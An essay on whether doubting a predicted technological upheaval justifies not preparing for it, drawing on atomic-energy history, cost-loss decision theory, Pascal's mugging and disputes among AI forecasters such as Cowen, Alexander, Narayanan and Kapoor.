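# Does doubting a technological upheaval justify not preparing for it?

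## Doubting a scenario and declining to prepare for it

People who doubt a predicted technological upheaval may think it impossible, unlikely, remote in time or too poorly supported to assess. Whether to prepare for it depends not only on that judgement but also on what the upheaval would destroy and what preparation would require. Many doubters nevertheless hold that nobody need prepare, since the upheaval will probably not come. People have disputed how far doubt justifies not preparing in the cases of atomic energy, pandemics and the year 2000 computer problem, and they now dispute it chiefly over advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

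The American physicist Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate, publicly cited his doubts about atomic energy as a reason not to fear it. The *Waikato Times*, a New Zealand newspaper, reported his address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in March 1930 under the heading *Science Will Save Mankind*. Some scientists had complained that colleagues preparing to tap the energy inside atoms were giving children matches to play with. Millikan replied that new evidence made it "highly improbable" that there was any appreciable amount of such energy to tap. He said people who feared that a careless scientist might blow up the earth could go home and "henceforth sleep in peace".

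Millikan (1928) based his view on serious physics. *Available Energy* combined Einstein's equation relating mass to energy with the exact atomic weights that the British scientist Francis Aston had measured. An atom can release energy by breaking up only if the pieces together weigh less than the whole. On Aston's figures, no element with an atomic weight below about 100 meets that condition when it throws off an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), and those elements make up more than 99 per cent of all matter. Heavy radioactive elements such as uranium do meet it, but Millikan set them aside because he considered their quantity negligible.

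In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium splits when neutrons strike it. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) calls this result totally unexpected. Less than seven years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Millikan was right about the common elements, and nobody has blown up the earth. But his reassurance did not hold for the rare elements he had set aside, or for a smaller disaster than the one he was mocking. One error picked with hindsight is poor evidence of how often doubters err, but it clearly shows the step from doubt to inaction.

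### The scenarios in dispute

A destabilising technology scenario describes a future in which a new technology undermines military, economic or political arrangements faster than people can repair them. An early example concerned atomic energy. The chemist Frederick Soddy warned in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives awaiting a detonator, and H. G. Wells drew on Soddy's later work for a novel about atomic war, as Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) noted. A biological example appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which includes new bioweapons among the dangers that AI-driven research could bring on too quickly for governments to handle. The best-known example in computing is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which follows the arrival of superhuman AI to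 two alternative endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race.

Speed is part of the definition of a technological upheaval. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate why by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual pace. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A doubter may accept that a technology will be powerful but still reject the scenario because they expect the technology to spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust.

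### Five kinds of doubt

The strongest doubt is that the scenario is impossible. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, assured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible it "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and added that he slept soundly. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) record the remark in *Nuclear Fission*, a study of what scientists expected from the atom in the four decades before fission was discovered and how they reacted to the discovery during 1939. The computer scientist Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues more narrowly that today's AI companies cannot build superintelligence, meaning AI too capable for people to control, but leaves open whether anyone ever could.

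Other doubters call the scenario possible but unlikely. In 1922 Aston considered whether turning hydrogen into helium might run out of control and detonate all the water on earth. He found the possibility interesting but its probability "too remote to be considered seriously".

People may also decline to prepare for a scenario because they think it is far off. Though it was common knowledge by 1939 that an atomic bomb had come closer, Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists thought the application too distant to explore its significance carefully. The physicists expected that if anyone made a weapon, it would be the next generation, but their own generation built the bomb.

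A fourth position is that nobody can assess the scenario. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that the "future is so uncertain" that worries about advanced AI cannot be meaningfully considered. It also quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing specific safeguards for such systems to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

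People with the last kind of doubt accept that the danger may be real but deny that anyone can do much about it. A reader in Guatemala, commenting on a post by the economist Bryan Caplan at Econlib (2016), listed cancer, car crashes and gun violence as things worth fearing and could not see why people worry about "remote, uncontrollable events". Strictly, this is doubt about whether preparing would help, and people who expect the upheaval can share it. The journalist Ezra Klein thinks human-level AI is imminent, but in a passage that the media scholar Dave Karpf quotes, he says that "it's not clear what it would mean to prepare".

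Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort doubts about AI along similar lines, but they classify them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the doubter is wrong. Asking how each doubt affects the probability of the scenario is fairer and more useful. An impossible scenario has a probability of zero, while an unlikely one has a low probability that someone still has to estimate. Distance in time moves the probability from this decade to a later one without necessarily reducing the total. A doubter who thinks the scenario is impossible to assess cannot claim that its probability is low, since an unknown probability might be high. Feeling helpless does not bear on the probability either, since a person can feel helpless about something that is certain to happen.

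### Three kinds of preparation

Preparation is anything people do before a scenario arrives to make it less likely or less harmful. One kind is gathering knowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, recommends independent testing of what AI systems can do and closer tracking of how far AI is automating AI research. Another kind is building the capacity to respond, through contingency plans, drills, stockpiles or institutions that can act quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose removing the bureaucratic obstacles that keep governments from using advanced AI, so that officials can keep up with events.

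The remaining kind of preparation restricts the technology by limiting what people or companies may build, own or publish. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) want an industry-wide pause in developing the most advanced AI, followed by an international agreement.

Doubting a scenario may be a reason to reject restrictions, such as a pause in AI development, without being a reason to reject research or building capacity. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject scenarios of sudden AI takeoff and argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Yet they make reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy, and they want society to become better able to absorb shocks and recover. Anyone who says that a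 scenario calls for no preparation has to reject every form of it, including those that require few resources.

### The inference in standard form

With the terms fixed, the reasoning that takes a doubter from disbelief to inaction runs as follows:

1. Reason R shows that the scenario is unlikely.
2. Unlikely scenarios need no preparation.
3. So this scenario needs no preparation.

R stands for whatever reason the doubter gives, such as that change is gradual, that institutions cope, or that past warnings were wrong. The argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts (1) and (2) must accept (3), so whether it succeeds depends on whether those premises are true.

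Premise (1) concerns credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. A common way to arrive at a credence is to start from a base rate, which is how often events of a certain kind have happened in a set of past cases called the reference class. The choice of class can decide the result. Cold Button Issues' *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* discusses Ryan Briggs's argument that people have often predicted the end of the world or its total upheaval, and that as far as anyone knows the predictions have always failed. The base rate is zero if the reference class is all predicted apocalypses, but above zero if the class is warnings by scientists about weapons their own discoveries might make possible, which includes Soddy's. Neither class is obviously the right one for AI, so a doubter who cites a base rate should defend the choice of class.

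Premise (2) is a claim about what is worth doing, so no amount of evidence about AI or atoms can establish it. Defence ministries act as though it were false. Sarma and colleagues observe that a war over Taiwan, or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, calls for comprehensive planning even if people think it improbable, because the consequences would be so large. But nobody can prepare for every imaginable disaster. Below some probability, a given preparation must stop being worthwhile, and that threshold depends on the stakes and on how much money and effort the preparation takes.

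Either premise can be false while the other is true. Millikan's argument failed because (1) was false, and it would have failed whether or not (2) was true. The defence planner accepts (1) for a particular war but rejects (2). Refuting a premise also does not prove that we should prepare. Klein rejects (1) for AI but still does not know what preparing would involve. Sarma and colleagues add that two people who accept the same forecasts may reach different decisions, since a government official and a venture capitalist weigh security against innovation differently. So neither believers nor doubters can settle whether to prepare by arguing only about how likely the scenario is.

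### The main parties

Caplan argues that "mighty social forces" have worked wonders so far, and he counts hostile AI among the disasters he thinks unlikely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) challenged that judgement point by point. The psychologist Steven Pinker distrusts forecasts of doom because he reads the record as showing that violence and poverty have declined over the long run. The economist Tyler Cowen took a similar view of AI in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He endorsed the claim of Sacks, then a White House adviser, that "Doomer narratives were wrong", because competing models were clustering at similar levels and none was pulling away.

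Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as fast as people and organisations change their habits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can do research would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and they want preparation to begin now, despite the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027* and the call for a pause.

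### How far forecasts for AI diverge in late 2026

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, vary with the wording of the question, so comparing them requires first checking their definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite one survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

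The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by their 25 per cent gives about a one-in-five chance by 2039, though multiplying medians from separate questions gives only an approximation.

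In the AI Futures Project's update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This standard of skill is higher than the panel's, yet the date is much earlier, so different definitions cannot explain most of the gap, although the panel's conditions about cost and agreement may add some years.

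New evidence accounts for part of the difference. The panel answered in spring, while the update relies on a later report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about four-fifths of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive model-based forecast in the group had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4 per cent. A forecast that changes this much in three months could change again. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* finds that named forecasters mostly pushed their dates back during 2025, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 brought them forward.

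Some doubters had treated the earlier delay as settling the question. When a co-author of *AI 2027* put the date back, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, told readers that they "can rest more easily", much as Millikan had told his. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* objects that people who make such statements, when pressed, rule out only a very narrow window of time, while officials use the statements to shape policy as if AGI were certainly decades away.

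Whether a technological upheaval happens is a separate question from whether it causes harm. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. It is correct to call such a catastrophe unlikely at either probability. Premise (1) is therefore true even if progress is rapid, and the case for doing nothing depends entirely on premise (2).

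## How unlikely a scenario must be before preparation stops paying

A council told there is a 20 per cent chance of ice will probably see none, but it still has to decide whether to grit the roads. Meteorologists have a rule for such decisions. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. Suppose gritting costs C and ice on untreated roads causes a loss L. If the council grits, it pays C whether or not ice forms. If it doesn't, it loses L on nights when ice forms and nothing on other nights, so over many nights with the same chance of ice, p, it loses an average of pL per night. Gritting is worth its cost when pL is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

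These thresholds are often low. Richardson cites studies that put C/L at 0.125 for road-gritting, 0.03 for drying raisins and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchards. A raisin grower with a C/L of 0.03 saves money on average by protecting the crop at a 4 per cent chance of rain, rather than waiting until rain is likely, even though the grower expects a dry day and will get one 24 times out of 25. So premise (2), that unlikely scenarios need no preparation, is false as a general rule.

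Protection rarely works completely. Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, therefore divide the loss into a part that action can prevent and a part that it cannot, and compare the cost with the preventable part alone. Let e be the fraction of the loss that a preparation removes. Someone who prepares then pays C + p(1 − e)L on average, against pL for someone who does not. Preparing is cheaper when

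peL > C, or equivalently when p > C/(eL).

The break-even probability is C/(eL). The formula also covers preparations that make an upheaval less likely rather than less harmful, because cutting p by a fraction e reduces the expected loss as much as cutting L by the same fraction.

Take an upheaval that would cost $1 trillion, and two programmes that would reduce the damage:

| Programme | Cost (C) | Share of loss removed (e) | Break-even probability | Average saving if p is 2% |
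|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | $1 billion | 10% | 1% | $2 billion |
| Larger | $50 billion | 50% | 10% | $10 billion |

A doubter who puts the chance at 2 per cent should accept the smaller programme, whose expected savings are twice its cost, and reject the larger one, which costs five times its expected savings. At 11 per cent both programmes are expected to save more than they cost, but a government that can have only one should still choose the smaller, because its expected net gain is $10 billion, against $5 billion for the larger. The larger programme has the greater expected net gain only above 12.25 per cent.

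### A loss that comes only once

Councils grit roads many times each winter, so they can expect their costs to approach the average. A technological upheaval may come once or never. In the thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) finds that the argument for maximising averages because it works best in the long run holds only under assumptions about which gambles will come up. A government faces many unrelated risks at once, and averaging over those is reasonable, but the reasoning weakens for a loss so large that nobody would be left to benefit from the average.

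People who worry about such losses usually have reason to act at lower probabilities than C/(eL). Richardson notes that risk-averse users will pay for protection earlier than the simple ratio implies. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the example of a month in which about one day in thirty brings a damaging frost and protection costs a tenth of the loss. A user who wants the lowest average loss does best with a system that gives false alarms on 8 per cent of the harmless days, while one who wants to limit the worst monthly totals does best with false alarms on 23 per cent. This supports paying for protection that works. But if a programme might fail completely, the worst outcome is to pay for it and still suffer the whole loss, so a cautious person could fairly ask for better odds before buying it.

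The philosopher Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. One of Price's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put it at about 1 in 100 launches. The engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had urged a delay the day before. Waiting for a warmer day would have taken time but removed that particular danger, so e was high, C was modest, and a low p was enough to justify waiting. Price's principle concerns L, and by itself it shows only that a grave risk deserves attention. Whether a given response is justified also depends on e and C.

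### Which quantity each doubt changes

Doubts about whether a scenario will happen, including those based on a record of failed warnings, lower p. A doubter has to say roughly by how much, since a p of 2 per cent and a p of 0.2 per cent lead to opposite decisions about the smaller programme. How far off the scenario is mainly affects when to prepare. People who think nobody can assess the scenario have no value for p, so they need another way to decide.

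The claims that change is gradual and that institutions cope are partly reasons to lower L, because people would repair much of the damage as it occurred even if the technology arrived. If institutions would absorb nine-tenths of the $1 trillion loss, L falls to $100 billion and the smaller programme breaks even at 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, provided that it still removes a tenth of what is left. The doubter at 2 per cent should then reject it. These claims can therefore justify inaction even for someone who is sure that the technology is coming. But anyone who has already lowered p because institutions will cope cannot lower L for the same reason.

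People who say that preparation would not help are claiming that e, the share of the damage it prevents, is small. Against a loss of $1 trillion, a $1 billion programme that prevents a tenth of one per cent of the damage would break even only if the upheaval were certain. But showing that one safeguard would not work leaves open whether another might, or whether research could find one. People who expect restrictions on a technology to do harm are arguing for a higher C, the cost of preparing, and how much harm to include in it is a separate dispute.

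### Doubt about one's own argument

A low value of p usually rests on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the reassuring argument is sound. The argument supplies only the probability of X if A is true. What a decision requires is

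P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

A safety report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The same correction matters for more ordinary doubts. Suppose a sceptical argument implies a 0.1 per cent chance of upheaval, the doubter is 90 per cent sure the argument is sound, and the chance is 10 per cent if it is unsound. The total chance, p, is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1 per cent. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound, so making the argument's conclusion more extreme hardly lowers the total. Even if the argument implied a chance of exactly zero, p would still be 1 per cent, which is about enough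 for the smaller programme to break even. At 0.1 per cent the programme would return ten cents on the dollar, while at 1.1 per cent it returns slightly more than it costs.

A one-in-ten chance of a serious mistake is a plausible assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription. Most such errors would not overturn a paper, and one estimate is that only 0.1 to 1 per cent of papers deserve retraction. But those papers are in established sciences, and forecasts of how a society will respond to a new technology rest on much less evidence. Physicists have also made serious mistakes when they knew the stakes. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers'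 model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Millikan's reassurance about atomic energy was wrong for a similar reason, because it left out uranium.

A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. A particle accelerator at Brookhaven ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. That case relied on the earth's long survival under cosmic rays, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The total probability of disaster therefore depends heavily on how likely disaster is if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. In the example above it was 10 per cent. A doubter who could defend 0.5 per cent would get a total of about 0.14 per cent, and could reasonably reject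 the smaller programme.

Doubters can also lower the floor on their probability estimate by adding a second argument. If two independent arguments each have a 90 per cent chance of being sound, and either would establish the 0.1 per cent figure, both fail only one time in a hundred and the total probability drops to about 0.2 per cent. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where they used three successive arguments to put a limit on the possible danger from microscopic black holes. The arguments have to be independent. A doubter who says that change will be gradual and that institutions will cope may have only one argument, if the institutions cope only because the change is gradual.

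Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong lowers high probabilities as well as raising low ones. If an argument implies certain disaster but has only an even chance of being sound, and the risk is otherwise 10 per cent, the resulting probability is 55 per cent. The correction usually matters much less for middling probabilities. It applies to the output of an argument, so a person whose estimate already allows for being wrong should not apply it again. The median expert's estimate of a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe under slow progress is an overall judgement of this kind, and correcting it further could count the same doubt twice.

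### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the version Kosonen gives, a stranger asks for a little money and promises in return to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension. The victim thinks this is almost certainly a lie but cannot rule it out completely, and the stranger can always raise the offer. The cost-loss rule has the same problem, because the break-even probability falls towards zero as L grows without limit. Kosonen also retells a version by Dylan Balfour, in which a stranger in a pub says that a deadly plague is coming and that the brewery behind a certain ale is developing the vaccine but cannot pay its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint might save humanity.

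The argument from fallibility appears to make this worse, because if no argument is certain, no probability is ever quite zero. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that they would have to forbid people from dropping pencils in case it ended the world. They reply that when nobody can name a mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel. This answers the pencil objection but helps less against a stranger with a story, because the story supplies a mechanism of sorts.

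Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes the blunter remedy of treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this three centuries ago, and Kosonen collects the thresholds proposed since. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of a fair coin landing tails fifty times in a row. This wide spread is a problem for the proposal, although Monton accepts that the threshold is partly subjective.

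A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Kosonen points out that extinction by an asteroid between one and two o'clock on a given afternoon in 2055 has a negligible probability, and so does extinction in any other single hour. Someone who ignores every such outcome ignores the whole risk. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, makes the related point that in some lotteries every outcome is improbable and none should be ignored. A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is bound to be improbable as written, but p in the cost-loss rule is the probability of the loss that a preparation would reduce, however that loss comes about.

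Refusing to let small probabilities count also creates problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas describe a devil who offers a dying person ten more years of happy life with a probability of 99.9 per cent, then a hundred years at very slightly worse odds, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after some 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving to enjoy the reward. Anyone who wants to stop must either say that at some step no increase in the reward, however large, could compensate for a tiny fall in the odds, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Kosonen (2025) reviews these arguments in *Expected Value Fanaticism* and calls the debate inconclusive. Putting an upper limit on how bad an outcome can be would also block the mugger's argument, but it has awkward consequences of its own.

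Preparation for advanced AI does not have to wait for philosophers to settle this, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are well above the proposed thresholds. Price calls them "very far from tiny". The experts' 2 per cent is two hundred times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three. Even the 0.1 per cent in the worked example, which is the sceptic's own conclusion before any allowance for error, is ten times that threshold. The smaller programme also does not depend on an astronomical loss. Its L is fixed at $1 trillion, and the mugger's trick works only if L can rise each time p falls.

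The objection is a serious one for some other risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had studied the collider's safety, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. The chance that such an estimate is mistaken is far larger than the estimate itself, so any remaining estimate of the risk rests almost entirely on guesses about unknown physics. People who multiply those guesses by the value of the whole earth are making nearly the same argument as the mugger. For an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years, Kosonen cites estimates from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. The low end is below the thresholds of both Buffon and Condorcet, and the high end is above them.

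Small probabilities can also enter through e, because a risk may be substantial while any one programme has little chance of affecting it. An online digest of Kosonen's work, headed *Summary*, gives a deliberately conservative estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. Buffon would ignore a probability that small, but Condorcet would not. Under the cost-loss rule, the spending breaks even when extinction counts as a loss of $100 trillion, or $12,500 for each of eight billion people, so it is justified even if human life is valued very modestly. A thousand programmes of that size would reduce the risk by a full percentage point if their effects simply added up. A government that rounded each programme's effect down to zero would fund none of them and forgo the whole reduction.

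### Many scenarios and one budget

A treasury that accepts all this still cannot fund everything. Anyone can list dozens of scenarios with a probability of around 1 per cent, and preparations for them compete for money with each other and with existing problems. The cost-loss rule compares a preparation with doing nothing, but a finance minister has to compare it with the next best use of the money. If that alternative would save $3 for every dollar spent, the preparation must do as well, which triples its break-even probability. The smaller programme would then need a probability of 3 per cent, so the doubter, who puts the probability at 2 per cent, should turn it down even though it would save twice its cost. Better uses for the money can therefore justify not preparing, even when the probability is far too large to round to zero.

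A 1 per cent scenario can still deserve priority, because programmes should be ranked by their expected saving per dollar, peL/C, and p is only one term in that. If another problem has a 50 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and spending $1 billion would remove a fifth of that loss, the expected saving only equals the cost, so the 2 per cent scenario should come first. If there are a hundred independent scenarios at 1 per cent each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63 per cent. A doubter who appeals to the number of scenarios can therefore no longer claim that disaster is unlikely, and has strengthened the case for measures that would help in several of them. For a response capacity useful in five of them, p is nearly 5 per cent.

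Risks also compete for public attention. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Price replies that regulators will have to deal with both, and that separate communities working on each would waste effort. That is persuasive when the two share a remedy. Otherwise, the near-term harms have a probability p close to 1, so someone asking for the next billion dollars for the remote risk has to show that its larger loss L makes up for its lower probability, even if the money might remove only a little of that loss.

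## The claim that nobody can predict such things

The cost-loss rule needs a value for p, and some doubters deny that anyone has one. Tyler Cowen gave the best-known version of this argument about AI in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Cowen expects AI to bring great upheavals in people's fortunes, ending the period of physical safety and slow technological change that is all most living Americans have known. But he thinks nobody can foresee how it will turn out, just as nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuel use had any real idea of the changes to come. He argues that people can predict the short-term results of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but are bad at predicting anything later.

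Cowen concludes that the right response to predictions of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He considers human extinction caused by AI a distant possibility, but he thinks the same of any other future people might describe, so he doesn't find the mere possibility impressive. He also distrusts how people come to fear it. Because destroying is easier than creating, anyone can quickly explain how everything might collapse, but few can easily describe how a transformed society would hold together. People who keep arguing about the future will therefore grow more pessimistic, whether or not they have learned anything.

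This is a plausible account of a bias, but if destruction really is easier than creation, that is also some reason to expect destruction. Cowen is also selective in his agnosticism, since he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is a long-term forecast of the kind he says nobody can make.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33 per cent, looked for a better argument in Cowen's post and considered three.

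Cowen may have been relying on a base rate. On that view, things very rarely kill all of humanity, so people should keep their estimate of the risk very low until someone offers strong evidence, which nobody can do when so much is uncertain. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the earth. The fact that no starship has ever killed humanity would be no comfort, because none has ever come. He adds that the risk from AI seems near zero if we compare AI with past inventions, but near 100 per cent if we compare it with more intelligent species succeeding less intelligent ones.

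Cowen might instead have been counting possibilities, so that if AI could turn out in a hundred ways and only one is extinction, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent. This works only if the possibilities are equally likely and equally specific. Otherwise, anyone could make the starship seem as safe as they liked by inventing more stories about the aliens, who might be scientists, missionaries or traders.

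Alexander's last guess is that Cowen assigned zero probability to anything unproved. Alexander says doctors did this early in the coronavirus outbreak. They found no studies of whether the virus spread between people, announced that there was no evidence that it did, and opposed precautions without asking for evidence that it could not spread.

The reply about counting is the most damaging, because it addresses something close to what Cowen wrote. Each detailed future is unlikely, but that doesn't make extinction unlikely, since many different futures could end in it. Similarly, an asteroid is unlikely to strike in any given hour, but that doesn't make an eventual strike unlikely.

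Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has the same weakness. He says that people who know nothing about whether a statement is true should give it a 50 per cent probability, so anyone with a different figure needs a specific case for it. Suppose somebody who knows nothing about AI gives 50 per cent each to the statements that AI will end humanity, that it will bring lasting prosperity, and that it will change very little. The probabilities add up to 150 per cent, but they can't exceed 100 per cent because no two of the statements can be true together. Ignorance therefore doesn't justify 50 per cent any more than it justifies 1 per cent. But Alexander is right that "distant" is an estimate, and that Cowen owes his readers a reason for it.

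### Whether Alexander is fair to Cowen

In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen called Alexander's reply "a gross misrepresentation". He had reason to complain about how Alexander presented his conclusion. Cowen never wrote that everything would be fine, and he expected a lot of harmful disruption. Alexander quoted the passage about distant possibilities and then the line "we should take the plunge", but left out five paragraphs between them. In those paragraphs, Cowen argued that the quiet period was ending whatever anyone did, that no international agreement was available, and that waiting might let China take the lead. He later added that AI systems were already popular and cheap to run, that several institutions had them, and that developers might need to see more progress before they could make AI safer.

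These are reasons to think that halting AI would fail or cost too much. In the cost-loss rule, they make e small and C large, even if catastrophe is likely. They do not apply to every preparation, and Cowen did not say they did. His original post supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and mentions that he had funded some of it. Alexander left that out too. Cowen opposes restriction. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) quotes a summary of his view that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

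Alexander represents Cowen fairly on the narrower step from ignorance to low concern. Cowen does say that because nobody can foresee the future, the risk of extinction should not impress anyone very much. In support, he cites Knightian uncertainty, which means uncertainty to which nobody can attach odds. But if nobody can attach odds to a catastrophe, nobody can call it a distant possibility either. So unpredictability doesn't support Cowen's view that the danger is small, though he has a separate argument against halting AI that depends on politics and costs.

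The political argument is also a forecast. In 2023 Cowen was sure that American regulators would not ban the new systems. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were warning of growing state control over AI. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and rumours that AI companies would need licences. Neither is a ban, but governments look more likely to restrict AI than Cowen allowed.

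### Probabilities that nobody can justify

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case. They accept forecasts of elections and of many AI milestones, and object only to governments basing policy on estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

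Forecasters usually start from a base rate. In car insurance, choosing a different reference class of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent, a difference insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main unknowns, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

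A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts larger than any that people have seen. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. No such model exists for AI, because the unknowns concern technical progress and government.

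The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent. The highest quarter of the experts' estimates were 12 per cent or more, at least a hundred times the lowest quarter of the superforecasters' estimates, which were close to zero. These differences remained after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

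A forecaster's good record on other questions would not show whether to trust their estimates of remote dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports a figure below 1 per cent. The first is plainly better, but an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the difference under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure. So a person who always exaggerates remote dangers can have an excellent record. The logarithmic rule also gives an unsure forecaster a reason to err on the high side, because it imposes an infinite penalty for calling something impossible that then happens.

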